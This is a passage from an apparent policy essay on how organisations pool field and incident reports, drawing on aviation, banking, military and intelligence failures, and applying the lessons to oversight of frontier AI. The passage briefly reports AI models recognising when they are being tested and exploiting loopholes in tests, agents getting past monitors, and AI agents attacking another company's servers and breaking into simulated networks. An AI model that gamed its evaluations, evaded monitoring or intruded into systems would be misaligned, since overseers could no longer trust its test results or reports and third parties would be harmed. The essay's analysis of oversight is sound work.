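The 15,214 encounters amount to 1.6 percent of airline flights at the airport in that period, and in many of them the pilots could probably see each other and were following the rules. The 85 closest encounters, about two a month, are more worrying.

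The army did not take part in ASIAS and collected no flight data from its helicopters for safety purposes. The airline took part but could not see the radar data. The FAA's air traffic branch had nearly all of this evidence and still missed the danger, so lack of access doesn't fully explain the failure. Its reviewers checked the 874 automated alerts mainly for rule violations and classed none as a near collision.

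Comparing Reagan National with other airports would have given an official little reason to worry about it. Airliners carry a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Near Reagan National it gave such instructions 13.9 times per 10,000 flights, against a national average of 21.7. These figures were accurate and comparable, but they missed the most dangerous place, because the system gives no such instructions to an aircraft descending below 900 feet, where the helicopter route met the approach path. ASIAS had detected some risk around two bridges farther from the airport, but could not detect it closer in.

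The controllers in the tower recognised the danger. After a near collision in 2013, they formed a working group with helicopter operators, which proposed moving or removing this stretch of the route. Their superiors did not adopt the proposal, and members recalled getting no explanation. The group also wanted the helicopter chart to mark "hotspots" where conflicts were likely, including the place where the aircraft later collided. The FAA refused because it used that term only for places on the ground.

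People on the spot had identified the place and suggested a remedy years before the crash, which weakens the usual excuse that warnings look obvious only in hindsight. A drawing of the route and the approach path would have shown that 75 feet was too little, without combining any reports. The FAA could not produce evidence of the yearly route reviews that its own rules required. FLYING's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision* reports that the NTSB included the failure to review routes and data, and to act on recommendations, in the probable cause.

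The FAA says it began using AI in February 2025 to find other places where helicopters and aeroplanes share airspace, and that it has made changes around two Los Angeles airports. The NTSB was not satisfied with the FAA's overall response, and in September 2026 it rated 11 of the FAA's 33 replies to its recommendations unacceptable, according to Ryan (2026), in *NTSB*.

### Why banks looked safe one at a time

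Before 2008, bank supervisors often missed dangers that many banks shared. An examiner who studies one bank tends to take the rest of the financial system as given. Suppose ten banks own mortgage securities and have insured them against losses with the same company. Each examiner can truthfully report that their bank is safe as long as the insurer pays. Someone with all ten reports could see that they all depend on one insurer, which has promised far more than it could pay if house prices fell across the country.

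This is roughly what happened with the American insurer AIG, which had sold such protection to many large banks. When AIG ran short of cash in September 2008, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend it up to $85 billion, partly because AIG's failure would have hurt many other firms at once.

Banks that don't share an insurer can also endanger each other. A plan to sell securities in an emergency can work for one bank but fail if every other bank has the same plan and the price collapses. Andrew Crockett, then head of the Bank for International Settlements, made this argument in 2000 when he urged supervisors to look at the whole financial system as well as each firm.

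A *stress test* estimates how each bank would fare in the same hypothetical crisis. The first large American test, in early 2009, covered the 19 largest banking companies. Supervisors specified a deep recession, including the fall in house prices and the rise in unemployment. The banks estimated their losses over two years, and teams of supervisors compared the estimates with each other and with the supervisors' own models. The supervisors projected total losses of about $600 billion and told ten of the companies to raise a combined $75 billion in capital. They also published each bank's results so investors could compare them.

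Confidence in the banks recovered after the test, but the test was not the only cause. The US Treasury had promised capital to any of the 19 that could not raise it privately, which would have reassured investors whatever the results.

A common exercise can also give false comfort, as a European bank stress test did in July 2010. National supervisors did much of the work, and only 7 of 91 banks failed, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion. Ireland's two largest banks passed, but by the end of November the country had needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks.

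In a *horizontal review*, supervisors examine one issue at several companies at once. An examiner who knows only one bank may not realise that its methods are unusually weak, or that every other bank has the same weakness. But a horizontal review helps little if nobody acts on it. The Government Accountability Office told Congress in 2009 that a 2006 review had found that none of the large banks examined had a stress-testing programme covering all its major risks. Supervisors did not press the banks hard to fix this until the financial crisis had begun.

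When every institution answers the same question, they can all miss the same risk. The Federal Reserve's main stress-test scenarios for 2022 and 2023 assumed recessions with falling interest rates, but the danger to Silicon Valley Bank came from rising rates. The bank was not yet due to take the test, but those scenarios would probably have missed its main problem anyway.

AI companies may have shared exposures too, such as the same monitoring tool or the same set of safety tests that models have learned to recognise. An evaluator at one company would see only an ordinary tool or test. A central office could find the exposure by asking every company what it depends on, preferably including some questions from local evaluators.

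### What useful pooling requires

Reports are hard to combine unless their authors define their terms the same way. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) reports that in the Washington case, ASIAS's first estimates of close encounters conflicted with later ones, and that there was no standard definition of such an encounter. The NTSB asked the FAA to write one and to publish a database of the encounters. ASIAS had already shown how a shared definition could work for risky landings. Its analysts and 22 airlines agreed, for example, to count any descent faster than 1,500 feet a minute for at least three seconds in the last 500 feet of an approach. Even so, Southwest took longer than it had expected to check that it was measuring the same thing as everyone else.

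AI makes some of this work easier, because a model can sort thousands of free-text reports that use different words for the same event. The FAA used one to summarise reports of close calls for the NTSB. But a model cannot recover information that nobody recorded. For example, about half the airliners using Reagan National did not save the milder collision warnings that still work at low altitude.

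People also need protection to report their own mistakes. ASIAS removes names and forbids using its data for punishment, and the FAA says airlines would not share sensitive data until such rules were in place. But the 2013 audit found that this confidentiality also kept the data from the FAA's own airline inspectors. Of the inspectors and analysts who knew about ASIAS, 74 percent thought seeing national trends would improve their work. The FAA had planned to give its staff some access in 2010, but in 2021 inspectors still could not see those trends.

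Removing names can also make it impossible to tell whether two reports describe the same event. The NTSB could not rule out such overlap when it counted close calls from several systems. An office that cannot recognise duplicates will become too confident, just as it would if it missed that several reports shared a source. A trusted intermediary can help by matching the records and passing on only the combined result.

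Anonymity will work less well for AI companies because there are few of them. If a report describes an unusual model with enough detail to be useful, readers in the industry will probably guess whose it is. The main protection for companies and their staff would therefore need to be limits on how officials may use a report, with an exception for recklessness.

Someone must also have the job of looking for danger, with enough time and authority to pursue it. More automation would not have solved this problem at Reagan National, because a computer had already picked out 874 encounters. The reviewers asked whether anyone had broken a rule, but they needed to ask why so many aircraft kept meeting in the same place. An AI regulator could easily make the same mistake by checking only whether each incident report met the legal deadline.

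Finally, the people who supply information need to get answers back. ASIAS sends each airline a comparison of its own record with the average for all participants. Before it received these comparisons, Southwest knew its landings were improving but could only guess whether they were good. But the comparisons can be slow to arrive. The airline in the Washington collision waited three to six months for its data to appear in the system.

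Helicopter operators near Washington were not told when their aircraft set off collision-avoidance alarms in airliners, and they were largely unaware of how often it happened. A helicopter without the collision-avoidance system gets no warning of its own, so its pilot may never know. One operator changed its procedures when it found out. The NTSB has asked the FAA to notify everyone involved soon after such an event, and a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) also has a section on notification. An AI company whose agent has probed another firm's servers may likewise not know until somebody tells it.

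## How armies and intelligence services have combined field reports

Unlike airlines, which pool reports to find hazards that nobody is concealing, armies and intelligence services have to combine reports about enemies who hide, sometimes within minutes. Their best-known success came in 1940, and their many failures since then have occurred at different points between the observer and the decision-maker.

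### British air defence in 1940

In the summer of 1940, the Royal Air Force had to find German bombers early enough for its fighters to climb and meet them. Radar stations on the south and east coasts detected aircraft over the sea, but they faced outwards and could not follow a raid inland. They were also bad at detecting low-flying aircraft. The RAF Benevolent Fund describes how thirty smaller radar stations and the volunteers of the Observer Corps made up for these weaknesses. The volunteers tracked aircraft by eye and ear from about a thousand posts.

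A single radar station could not locate a raid accurately because it measured distance well but direction badly. The stations telephoned their reports to a Filter Room at Bentley Priory, the headquarters of Fighter Command near London. Staff there drew the distance from each station as an arc on a map and looked for where the arcs crossed. They also had to judge whether two reports described the same raid. Within minutes they passed the result to the operations rooms of the command, its regional groups and the smaller sectors. The Observer Corps combined its sightings at its own centres and telephoned them to the groups and sectors. According to an article from Cobseo, a confederation of British service charities, this meant that commanders at every level worked from the same picture.

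Fighter Command centralised much of the work of combining reports but left most decisions to lower levels, much as in mission command. A group commander chose which squadrons to send, and a sector controller guided them by radio. Once the pilots saw the enemy, their leader in the air took over.

The staff also used colour to spot old information. The clocks in the operations rooms had coloured five-minute segments, and each counter on the map table had the colour of the segment in which its report arrived, so anyone looking at the table could see which positions were out of date. An office that combines reports on AI companies could mark the age of its findings in a similar way.

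Combining reports centrally could also multiply a mistake. On 6 September 1939, three days after Britain declared war, controllers sent fighters to meet a raid that did not exist. According to the usual explanation, a faulty radar station plotted aircraft behind it as if they were out at sea, so the controllers mistook each squadron that took off for more German bombers and sent up more squadrons. Spitfires shot down two British Hurricanes and killed one of the pilots.

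According to Cobseo, the single Filter Room could not cope as the number of radar stations grew, so the RAF set up filter rooms at the group headquarters. Dowding, the head of Fighter Command, had opposed this change. Even in the best example of central fusion, some of the combining eventually moved from the centre to the groups.

The system worked partly because the question was unusually easy. Everyone wanted to know where the bombers were, how many there were and how high they were flying, and the pilots found out within the hour whether the answer was right. The RAF had also practised for several years before the war.

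### The Hamlet Evaluation System

The American command in Vietnam tried to measure how far the South Vietnamese government had won control of the countryside, which was a much harder question. From January 1967, the American adviser in each district graded every hamlet there once a month, from A to E, on 18 indicators. These covered both security and development, such as schools and health care. Officers at province level reviewed the ratings and sent them to Saigon, where a computer combined those for more than 12,000 hamlets.

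*Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (Pool, Fowler and colleagues, 1968) found no sign that the advisers inflated their ratings to please their superiors, although people often assume they did. Starting in August 1967, the researchers interviewed advisers in 40 districts for the US Army, and in 28 of these they also sent Vietnamese students to interview 543 villagers and 66 hamlet officials. Only two of the 40 advisers said that a Vietnamese official had pressed them to change a rating. Officers are unlikely to admit to a team sponsored by the Army that they inflated reports, but ratings also did not climb steadily during an adviser's tour, which supports the advisers' account.

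The researchers produced their own ratings from the interviews and compared them with the advisers' ratings. In the table, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no agreement.

| Source of the comparison rating | Security | Development | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamlet chiefs | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Researchers' own judgment | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Villagers | – | – | 0.07 |

The advisers and the villagers were within one grade of each other for 69 percent of hamlets, but chance alone would have produced 67 percent. This does not show that the advisers were wrong, because the villagers knew about fewer subjects and the interviews were a rough measure. The advisers agreed more closely with the hamlet chiefs, but nearly half the advisers used village and hamlet chiefs as sources, so in some cases both assessments may have reflected the chiefs' opinions.

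The form caused much of the trouble. Seventy percent of the advisers had difficulty fitting what they saw into its categories. One indicator depended on how long enemy troops would take to reach a hamlet, but advisers did not know whether to assume the troops would walk or come by motorised boat. Some advisers gave hamlets the lowest grade for health care because no medical team visited, even though a good government clinic was five kilometres away. The detailed instructions allowed advisers to count the clinic, but the form mentioned only visits. Advisers could not count Catholic schools.

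Local knowledge seems to have helped. Of the 16 advisers who had learned some Vietnamese, 14 gave ratings that were on average within a grade of the researchers', compared with 6 of the 12 who had not. Ratings were also that close in all nine districts with a civilian adviser, but in only 11 of the 19 without one. Advisers who had served longer agreed with the researchers less often. Ten of the 11 in their first three months agreed, but only 8 of the 13 who had been there more than seven months. Most of those who disagreed were more optimistic than the researchers. They may have learned things that the interviews missed, or they may have come to share the outlook of the officials they worked with, but the samples are too small to tell which.

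Pool and colleagues concluded that the system was "basically sound" for following trends, though not for judging any one hamlet. An adviser who is always slightly too hopeful will still record improvements. But half of the advisers changed some of their predecessor's ratings in their first month. The researchers recommended marking with an asterisk any change that reflected a new opinion rather than a new event. Without the asterisk, an analyst in Saigon could not tell whether a rating had risen because the hamlet was safer or because its adviser was new. An office that relies on rotating evaluators to follow AI companies would have the same problem.

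In late 1967, American officials used the totals to argue that the war was going well, since about two thirds of the population seemed to live in fairly secure places. At the end of January 1968, Communist forces attacked more than a hundred towns and cities in the Tet Offensive. The figure was not exactly false, but it described conditions in hamlets and could not have revealed an army preparing to attack towns. The researchers also had not tested it in the hamlets where the enemy was strongest, because interviewing people there was too dangerous.

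There was evidence of the build-up, but in this case superiors distorted the reporting. In August 1967 the command's intelligence chief, General Phillip Davidson, told his staff that estimates of enemy combat strength had to show a steady decline, which he believed was happening. This instruction made it hard for his subordinates to correct him. Some officers noticed that far more troops were arriving from North Vietnam in the last months of the year, but they could not get this into the official reports.

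### The case against central metrics

Statistics can also change what people in the field do. *The War in Numbers* describes how American commanders in Vietnam pressed naval patrols to search more boats. The crews went where fishing boats were most numerous, because they could search many quickly, and spent less time where they were more likely to find the enemy.

Ben Connable, a former Marine officer at RAND, argued against such measures in general in a 2012 study of Vietnam and Afghanistan. He concluded that assessments of counterinsurgency relied too heavily on combined figures that were often inaccurate and misleading, according to a summary in Small Wars Journal, *Embracing the Fog of War* (2012). A review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, also titled *Embracing the Fog of War*, lists three objections: headquarters may choose the wrong things to count, units may count them inconsistently,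 and officials may misread the result. Connable also saw a contradiction in fighting a war through local solutions while judging it by national averages.

The reviewer further argues that even accurate counts can mislead. Roadside bombs might increase in two hamlets that look identical on paper, in one because a retreating enemy is making a last effort and in the other because insurgents are settling in. The same number would then mean opposite things, and adding the two counts together would lose that information. Similarly, a rise in monitoring alerts at an AI company could mean that the models are behaving worse or that somebody has repaired the monitor.

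Connable proposed *contextual assessment*, in which each headquarters writes its own account and attaches the accounts of the units below it. A reader in the capital can then trace a conclusion back to the battalion that supplied it. This preserves far more local knowledge than a grade does, but it takes a lot of reading, and leaders who must divide troops or money among hundreds of districts need some way to compare them. Small Wars Journal has also published the opposite argument, that commanders in Afghanistan misjudged the war and should have adopted something like the Hamlet Evaluation System.

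The reviewer points out that Connable's objections seem to apply to every kind of war, not only to counterinsurgency, but they do not apply equally to all information. Fighter Command combined numbers successfully because a bomber at 15,000 feet over Kent meant the same thing to everyone. Central counting works for facts like this, and an AI regulator has some, such as how many of a company's agents run without monitoring.

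### Analysts who travel

*Fixing Intel* (Flynn, Pottinger and Batchelor, 2010) argued that American forces in Afghanistan had plenty of analysts, but that most were in the wrong places. It said that battalions knew a great deal about their districts but had too few people to write it up, while larger headquarters had scores of analysts and little to analyse. The paper described moving up the hierarchy as usually "a journey into greater degrees of cluelessness", and reported that analysts in Kabul and Washington felt their job was like fortune telling. Michael Flynn was the senior intelligence officer in Afghanistan, so he was criticising an organisation he helped to run.

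Their main example is Nawa, a farming district of 70,000 people where 800 Marines arrived in July 2009. The battalion's intelligence officers sent their analysts out to the companies instead of keeping them at the command post. Every night each analyst reported by radio what they had learned that day. The deputy intelligence officer typed up a single report and ended the call with a new list of questions. The questions were first about roads, bridges and wells, and later about what people thought of the insurgents. The Marines learned that village elders quietly resented the Taliban for taking their authority and giving it to young fighters. The battalion then worked with the district governor to restore the elders' council. Within five months, attacks with improvised bombs had fallen by 90 percent.

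Almost none of this reached headquarters through official reports. Word of the success came from American newspapers instead, and one of the three authors had to fly to Nawa to find out how it had happened.

They proposed that selected analysts travel between units like reporters, collect what people there already knew and bring it back to regional information centres. Each analyst would cover every subject in a few districts instead of one subject across a province. They compared this to a newspaper assigning a reporter to each football team rather than one to all the league's punters. The centres would write up each important district about every six weeks, keep secrecy to a minimum, and have a room where an aid worker without security clearance could talk to an analyst over tea. The existing military fusion centres could not do this because they worked behind locked doors and concentrated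 on finding insurgents to kill or capture.

Such a centre might pass on the story of a southern village where foreigners built a well in the middle of the village and the women destroyed it, because the long walk to the river had been their only chance to meet. The next engineer would need to know this, but no form would have had a place to record it.

A Pentagon spokesman welcomed the paper as "candid, critical self-assessment", according to CENTCOM, the American military command for the region. Its diagnosis is convincing, because Flynn and his colleagues consulted hundreds of people and had little reason to exaggerate their own failings. The evidence for their remedy is thinner, and they admit that it is anecdotal. Nawa also had a charismatic governor and one soldier, Marine or policeman for every 50 residents. The five months ran from midsummer into winter, when fighting in Afghanistan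 usually slows. In 2016, after most foreign troops had left, the Taliban captured the district centre.

Even so, travelling analysts are a sensible answer to the loss of soft information. An analyst on a visit can ask why a number changed, which an analyst with only a spreadsheet cannot do. An analyst who spent a week with each AI company's evaluators might also notice that two teams were describing the same fault in different words.

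### Warnings before 11 September 2001

On 10 July 2001, Kenneth Williams, an FBI agent in Phoenix, sent a memo to headquarters and to the New York office. Williams had noticed that an unusual number of people under investigation were studying aviation in Arizona, and he suspected that Osama bin Laden was sending students to American flight schools. He recommended that the FBI list the schools, contact them, discuss the theory with other agencies and ask for information on foreign students' visas.

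The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, reported in 2004 that no manager at headquarters had seen the memo before 11 September, although it was addressed to several. The New York office took no action.

Five weeks after Williams wrote, staff at a flight school in Minnesota became suspicious of Zacarias Moussaoui, who had little flying experience but wanted to train on a simulator for large airliners. They called the FBI, and immigration officers arrested him on 16 August for overstaying a visa. Agents in Minneapolis feared a hijacking and wanted to search his laptop. Headquarters thought they had too little evidence of the link to a foreign terrorist group that a warrant required. The agents asked for help from abroad, but British officials treated the request as routine. On 13 September, two days after the attacks, the British learned that Moussaoui had attended an al-Qaeda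 training camp.

On 23 August the director of the CIA received a briefing titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but regarded the matter as the FBI's. The acting director of the FBI apparently heard nothing about the case until after the attacks.

One headquarters unit that handled the Minneapolis request was also an addressee of the Phoenix memo. Anyone who had read both would have had a reason to take Moussaoui more seriously. The commission thought the memo might well have had that effect, but did not believe it would have uncovered the plot on its own. Williams was thinking mainly of bombs on aircraft, not suicide pilots.

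Williams and the Minneapolis agents put what they knew in clear writing, and one person could have combined their reports by reading a few pages. But nobody had the job of bringing the reports together. Headquarters also judged the Moussaoui case by whether the evidence would satisfy a court, rather than by how bad the consequences would be if the agents were right.

### The observers on the Gaza border

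Before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Israeli officials had put the pieces together and did not believe the result.

The Israeli army's border observers were mostly young women on national service. Each watched camera feeds of one stretch of the Gaza fence for hours every day, knew its routines and noticed when they changed. Survivors and relatives later told journalists that in the months before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the observers had reported men training to storm the fence, practising on a model tank and studying the border with maps. The survivors and relatives said superiors had dismissed these reports.

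Israeli intelligence had also obtained a Hamas plan, which it called "Jericho Wall", for a mass attack through the fence. According to a November 2023 *New York Times* report, an analyst had warned in July that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan. A colonel praised the analysis but considered the scenario imaginary.

On 7 October Hamas and its allies broke through the fence in many places, killed about 1,200 people and took some 250 hostages. At the Nahal Oz base, where many of the observers worked, they killed 53 soldiers and took seven observers hostage.

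In February 2025 the Israeli army published the main findings of its inquiry into the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The inquiry found that for years the army's leaders had believed that Hamas was deterred, did not want a full-scale war and could not carry out such an attack. They also expected a clear warning if this changed. A colonel who held these beliefs could explain any report of training as routine exercise or bravado, so more reports of the same kind would not have helped much. It might have helped to decide in advance which observations would count against these beliefs, such as an exercise that matched Hamas's captured attack plan step by step.

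The observers' account is credible because it fits what the analyst noticed independently, but it comes largely from interviews after the attack. There is also no public count of how often observers raised similar alarms in quieter years, so it is hard to say how unusual the 2023 warnings would have looked to a reasonable officer at the time.

### Bodies built to connect reports

After 2001, the United States set up new organisations to stop such warnings from getting lost. By 2012 it had more than 70 state and local *fusion centers*, where police and other officials collected information on possible threats and shared it with federal agencies. The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations spent two years examining them. Its October 2012 report covered 13 months of intelligence they had sent to the Department of Homeland Security in 2009 and 2010.

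Department reviewers had cancelled 188 of the 574 unclassified draft reports, often because they contained nothing useful or might have broken privacy rules. Only 94 of the 386 published reports had any connection to terrorism, and many of these appeared months late or duplicated what the FBI already had. The subcommittee found no case in which the reports had uncovered a terrorist threat. The department could not say how much it had spent on the centres since 2003, and estimated between $289 million and $1.4 billion.

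In November 2011, the Illinois centre wrongly reported that Russian hackers had broken into a local water company's computers and destroyed a pump, and the department passed on the claim. A contractor had logged in from Russia five months earlier, while on holiday there, because the company had asked for help. A telephone call to the contractor would have explained the login, but the analysts combined the Russian internet address with the broken pump and assumed that one explained the other.

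The department replied that the subcommittee's work was out of date, inaccurate and misleading. It said that the senators had ignored the information federal agencies passed to local police. Joseph Lieberman, who chaired the full committee, also disagreed with the report and said that fusion centres had helped in several terrorism cases. Staff of the House Homeland Security Committee reviewed the centres in 2013 and were less critical, but they also found that the centres were not reaching their full potential.

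The critics of the report have a point, because the investigators examined only one of the centres' products. Most American states also go years without a serious terrorist plot, so even an excellent centre would rarely find one. But that rarity is a reason to doubt the design too, because analysts with little to report will tend to report something anyway, and weak reports make good ones harder to find. An AI incident office in a state with few developers could have the same problem.

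The National Counterterrorism Center had the opposite problem: too much to read. The government created it in 2004 to combine what all the agencies knew about terrorism. On 18 November 2009, a Nigerian banker told American officials in Abuja that his son, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, had come under the influence of extremists and might be in Yemen. The embassy informed Washington, and the centre added his name to a database of about half a million people. Other agencies knew that al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen was planning attacks, and had fragments of information about a Nigerian. On 25 December, Abdulmutallab tried to set off a bomb in his underwear on a flight carrying nearly 300 people to Detroit. The bomb caught fire but did not explode, and passengers overpowered him.

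The White House concluded in January 2010 that the agencies had shared the information this time. Analysts at both the CIA and the centre could have found all of it, but none of them put it together. They were concentrating on threats to Americans in Yemen, and nobody was clearly responsible for following a lead to its end. The State Department had also misspelled Abdulmutallab's name in a search, so it missed that he held an American visa. The Senate Intelligence Committee listed 14 failures that May and concluded that the centre was not properly organised for its main task.

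Software can now match misspelled names and search every database at once, so some of these failures should be easier to prevent. Agencies would still have to assign someone to call the embassy back. The reforms after 2001 had given many people access to the evidence, and each could assume that someone else was looking at it.

### Signals, noise and hindsight

The historian Roberta Wohlstetter gave the classic explanation of such failures in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). She called a clue to a particular danger a *signal*, and the mass of irrelevant or misleading information around it *noise*. American officials had many signals before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, including decoded messages asking a spy for the positions of ships in the harbour. But they also had messages about other ports, and good reasons to expect an attack elsewhere. The signals are easier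 to recognise today because the target is known.

One signal came from a radar station in Hawaii. At 7:02 on the morning of the attack, two soldiers there saw the largest group of aircraft they had ever had on their screen. They telephoned the information centre, where most of the staff had just gone off duty. The officer who remained had almost no training and knew that American bombers were probably due from California, so he told the soldiers not to worry. Those bombers were in fact on their way, from nearly the same direction. Hawaii had radar and telephones much like Britain's, but it lacked the trained staff who in Britain would have checked whose aircraft they were.

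The political scientist Richard Betts argued in 1978, in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, that failures like these are inevitable. Evidence before an attack is nearly always ambiguous, and every remedy creates problems of its own. If officials respond to weaker signals, they will raise more false alarms, and people will stop listening. Israel called up some of its reserves in May 1973, when it feared an Egyptian attack that did not come. That false alarm made it harder to take the signs seriously in October, when Egypt and Syria did attack. When a colleague is assigned to argue against the majority view, the dissent soon becomes a ritual that everyone discounts. After the 1973 war, Israeli military intelligence set up a unit to argue against the prevailing view, and it still existed in 2023.

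Betts makes a strong case that no reorganisation will abolish surprise, but some arrangements may still fail less often than others. Britain's air defence made mistakes throughout 1940 and still found most of the large raids.

It is much harder to say how often the other arrangements fail, because people mostly investigate disasters. Suppose evaluators at AI companies send a central office 200 warnings in a year. Five are serious, and the office acts on four of them. Investigators looking into the fifth will find an observer who was right, a memo that nobody answered and an official who preferred a comforting explanation. They probably won't look at the 195 warnings that came to nothing, although some of those were just as well written. The office might have had to act on another 40 of them to catch the one serious problem it missed. A reader of the investigators' report would think the office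 ignores its observers, even though it acted on four of the five serious warnings.

Successful warnings are also easy to mistake for false alarms. If defenders react to a warning and the enemy calls off the attack, the person who raised the alarm looks foolish. Likewise, an AI company that fixes its monitoring after a warning may never learn whether an agent would have got past it without the fix.

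The cases here are therefore good evidence of how warnings get lost, but not of how often this happens. Only the studies of Vietnamese hamlets and American fusion centres covered both good and bad reports, and neither had a reliable record of what was true. A central office could gather better evidence if it kept every warning it received, recorded why it did or did not act on each one, and checked a year later how each had turned out.

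## National and international syntheses of frontier AI risk

The main international assessments of frontier AI are based on published research, unlike intelligence analysis, which relies largely on secret reports. Their writers can compare studies of many companies' models, which an evaluator inside one company cannot do. But they usually learn about events inside AI companies late, and only if somebody publishes an account.

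### How the International AI Safety Report is made

The governments that met at the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, started this series of reports. According to IISD, a Canadian policy institute, the British government commissioned the 2026 edition, and the report's secretariat works within the UK AI Security Institute.

More than 30 people, led by Yoshua Bengio, wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. The team then sent a full draft to senior researchers, representatives of industry and civil society, and experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The writers made the final decisions on the text, so governments could object to a sentence but not remove it. The report makes no policy recommendations, which probably made it easier for so many governments to take part.

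The team considered evidence published before December 2025. The report came out on 3 February 2026, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The evidence varies a lot in quality. There are many real cases of fraud using AI-generated media to study, but the evidence for some future dangers comes from laboratory experiments, modelling and theory. An asterisk marks references in the report that come mainly from AI companies.

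When experts disagree, the writers usually describe each side's view. On jobs, for example, they report that some economists expect new work to replace what AI takes over, while others expect AI to cut employment and wages significantly. They do not say in their summary how many economists hold each view. For progress up to 2030, they use four OECD scenarios, ranging from stagnation to rapid acceleration. This approach is honest, but it gives little help to a minister deciding which future to plan for. The forecasts the team developed with the Forecasting Research Institute are more useful for that purpose.

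The benefit of combining studies is clearest in testing. The synthesis found that models now more often recognise when they are being tested and more often exploit loopholes in the tests. An evaluator who saw this in only one model might reasonably attribute it to that model's training. When many models do it, it is more likely that safety testing before release has become less reliable in general, and every evaluator should allow for that.

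### What the writers cannot see

Bengio's team acknowledges that developers publish only part of what they know about their training data, the safety problems that arose during development, and their models' results on internal tests. Developers also have internal models that are more capable than any on sale. Outsiders can seldom check a developer's account by repeating the work, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

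Industry reviewers only partly solve this problem. A reviewer from an AI company may know that a statement about the limits of current models is out of date. But the published evidence would not support a correction, and the reviewer's employer might not allow one.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that developers disclose the capabilities and uses of the models they deploy internally, the safeguards on them and how the company governs them. The paper pays particular attention to tasks that shape the developer's own research or infrastructure, such as evaluating other models or generating their training data. Such disclosures would give a panel much better material, but they would contain only what a company knew and was willing to write down, so they would be unlikely to reveal that staff had stopped reading the alerts.

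### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus in August 2025 and asked it to report every year, according to the United Nations. Its 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates and serve until February 2029, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. They published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, in time for a meeting of governments in Geneva the following week. The panel's first full annual report is meant to inform the next such meeting, which the panel's *Preliminary Report* page lists for May 2027.

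The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) covers more subjects than Bengio's team, including health, farming, children's rights and culture, but its mandate excludes military uses of AI. The panel describes its report as a "broad consensus" in which no member has to endorse every point. It lists subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including how far AI raises the danger of engineered pandemics and whether existing ways of governing AI work. The panel counted over 40 types of governance instrument and found that they rarely include measurements of their real-world effectiveness.

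Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel has smoothed over its disagreements, although its mandate is to document them. They want it to publish minority views and the threshold for consensus. They also object that the report names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without saying how much each gave, and that it contains no declarations of members' interests. They add that the panel warns against relying on developers' assessments of their own systems, but bases much of its account of AI's capabilities on evidence from developers and groups close to them.

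The complaint about disagreement seems the most serious. A government that reads "broad consensus" cannot tell whether 25 or 39 members agreed with a finding, and it might act differently depending on which it was. Tucker and colleagues themselves say the missing declarations are not evidence of capture. These critics are also hardly hostile to the panel, since one of them, Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating it.

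The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report are less independent of each other than they look. Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, and the panel cites the report as a source. Both describe policymakers as facing an "evidence dilemma", in which they must act before the evidence is clear or risk acting too late. That judgment may well be right, but officials should not count its appearance in both documents as two separate confirmations.

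### How quickly a synthesis goes out of date

METR estimated in November 2026 that the length of the software tasks AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. It measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need, and counts a model as able to complete tasks of a given length if it succeeds half the time. At that rate, the tasks become roughly ten times as long between one annual report and the next.

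The UN panel's July report cites a slower rate of one doubling every four to seven months. The table uses three rates to show how much longer the tasks would have become since a report's evidence cut-off.

| Age of the evidence | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 1.5 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 3.2 times |
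| 12 months | 3.3 times | 8 times | 10 times |
| 14 months | 4 times | 11 times | 15 times |

The evidence in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* was about two months old when the report was published. If the next edition follows the same schedule, officials will be relying on evidence that is 14 months old by the time it appears. At METR's rate, AI systems will by then be able to complete tasks about 15 times as long as they could at the cut-off. Events can make a report outdated even sooner. The UN panel published its report on 1 July, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face the same month.

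A tenfold increase in the length of tasks that AI agents can complete does not mean ten times the danger. Some parts of a report also stay accurate much longer than others. A sentence about what agents cannot do may be wrong by the summer, but it will probably still be true in the next edition that test scores are a poor guide to behaviour in real use and that companies keep their training data to themselves. Readers would benefit from knowing which findings the writers expect to last, as the coloured counters at Fighter Command showed which positions were old.

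Bengio, Clare and Prunkl concluded in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the field moves too fast for a single annual report, and they began to publish shorter updates between editions. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) released the First Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* in October 2025, about nine months after the first edition. It covers capabilities and their implications for risk. Bengio and colleagues released a second update, on technical safeguards and risk management, on 25 November.

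If updates appeared every four months, with the same two months between cut-off and publication, the evidence would never be more than six months old. At METR's rate, the length of tasks AI can complete would have grown at most about threefold since the cut-off, instead of fifteenfold. But each of the 2025 updates covered only part of the main report's subject, so officials had to work out which older chapters were still accurate. Both also came out late in the year, leaving most of 2025 without an update.

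The UN panel plans thematic briefs. The subjects it has mentioned so far include child safety, the environment and financial markets, but not the security of AI agents.

### Governments that test models themselves

Government testers can produce new evidence without waiting for others to publish it. The UK AI Security Institute tests whether models from several developers can break into simulated company networks it has built. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to get through a small, weakly defended one. On 1 December, the institute reported that two OpenAI models had compromised its most difficult network in every completed run (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*).

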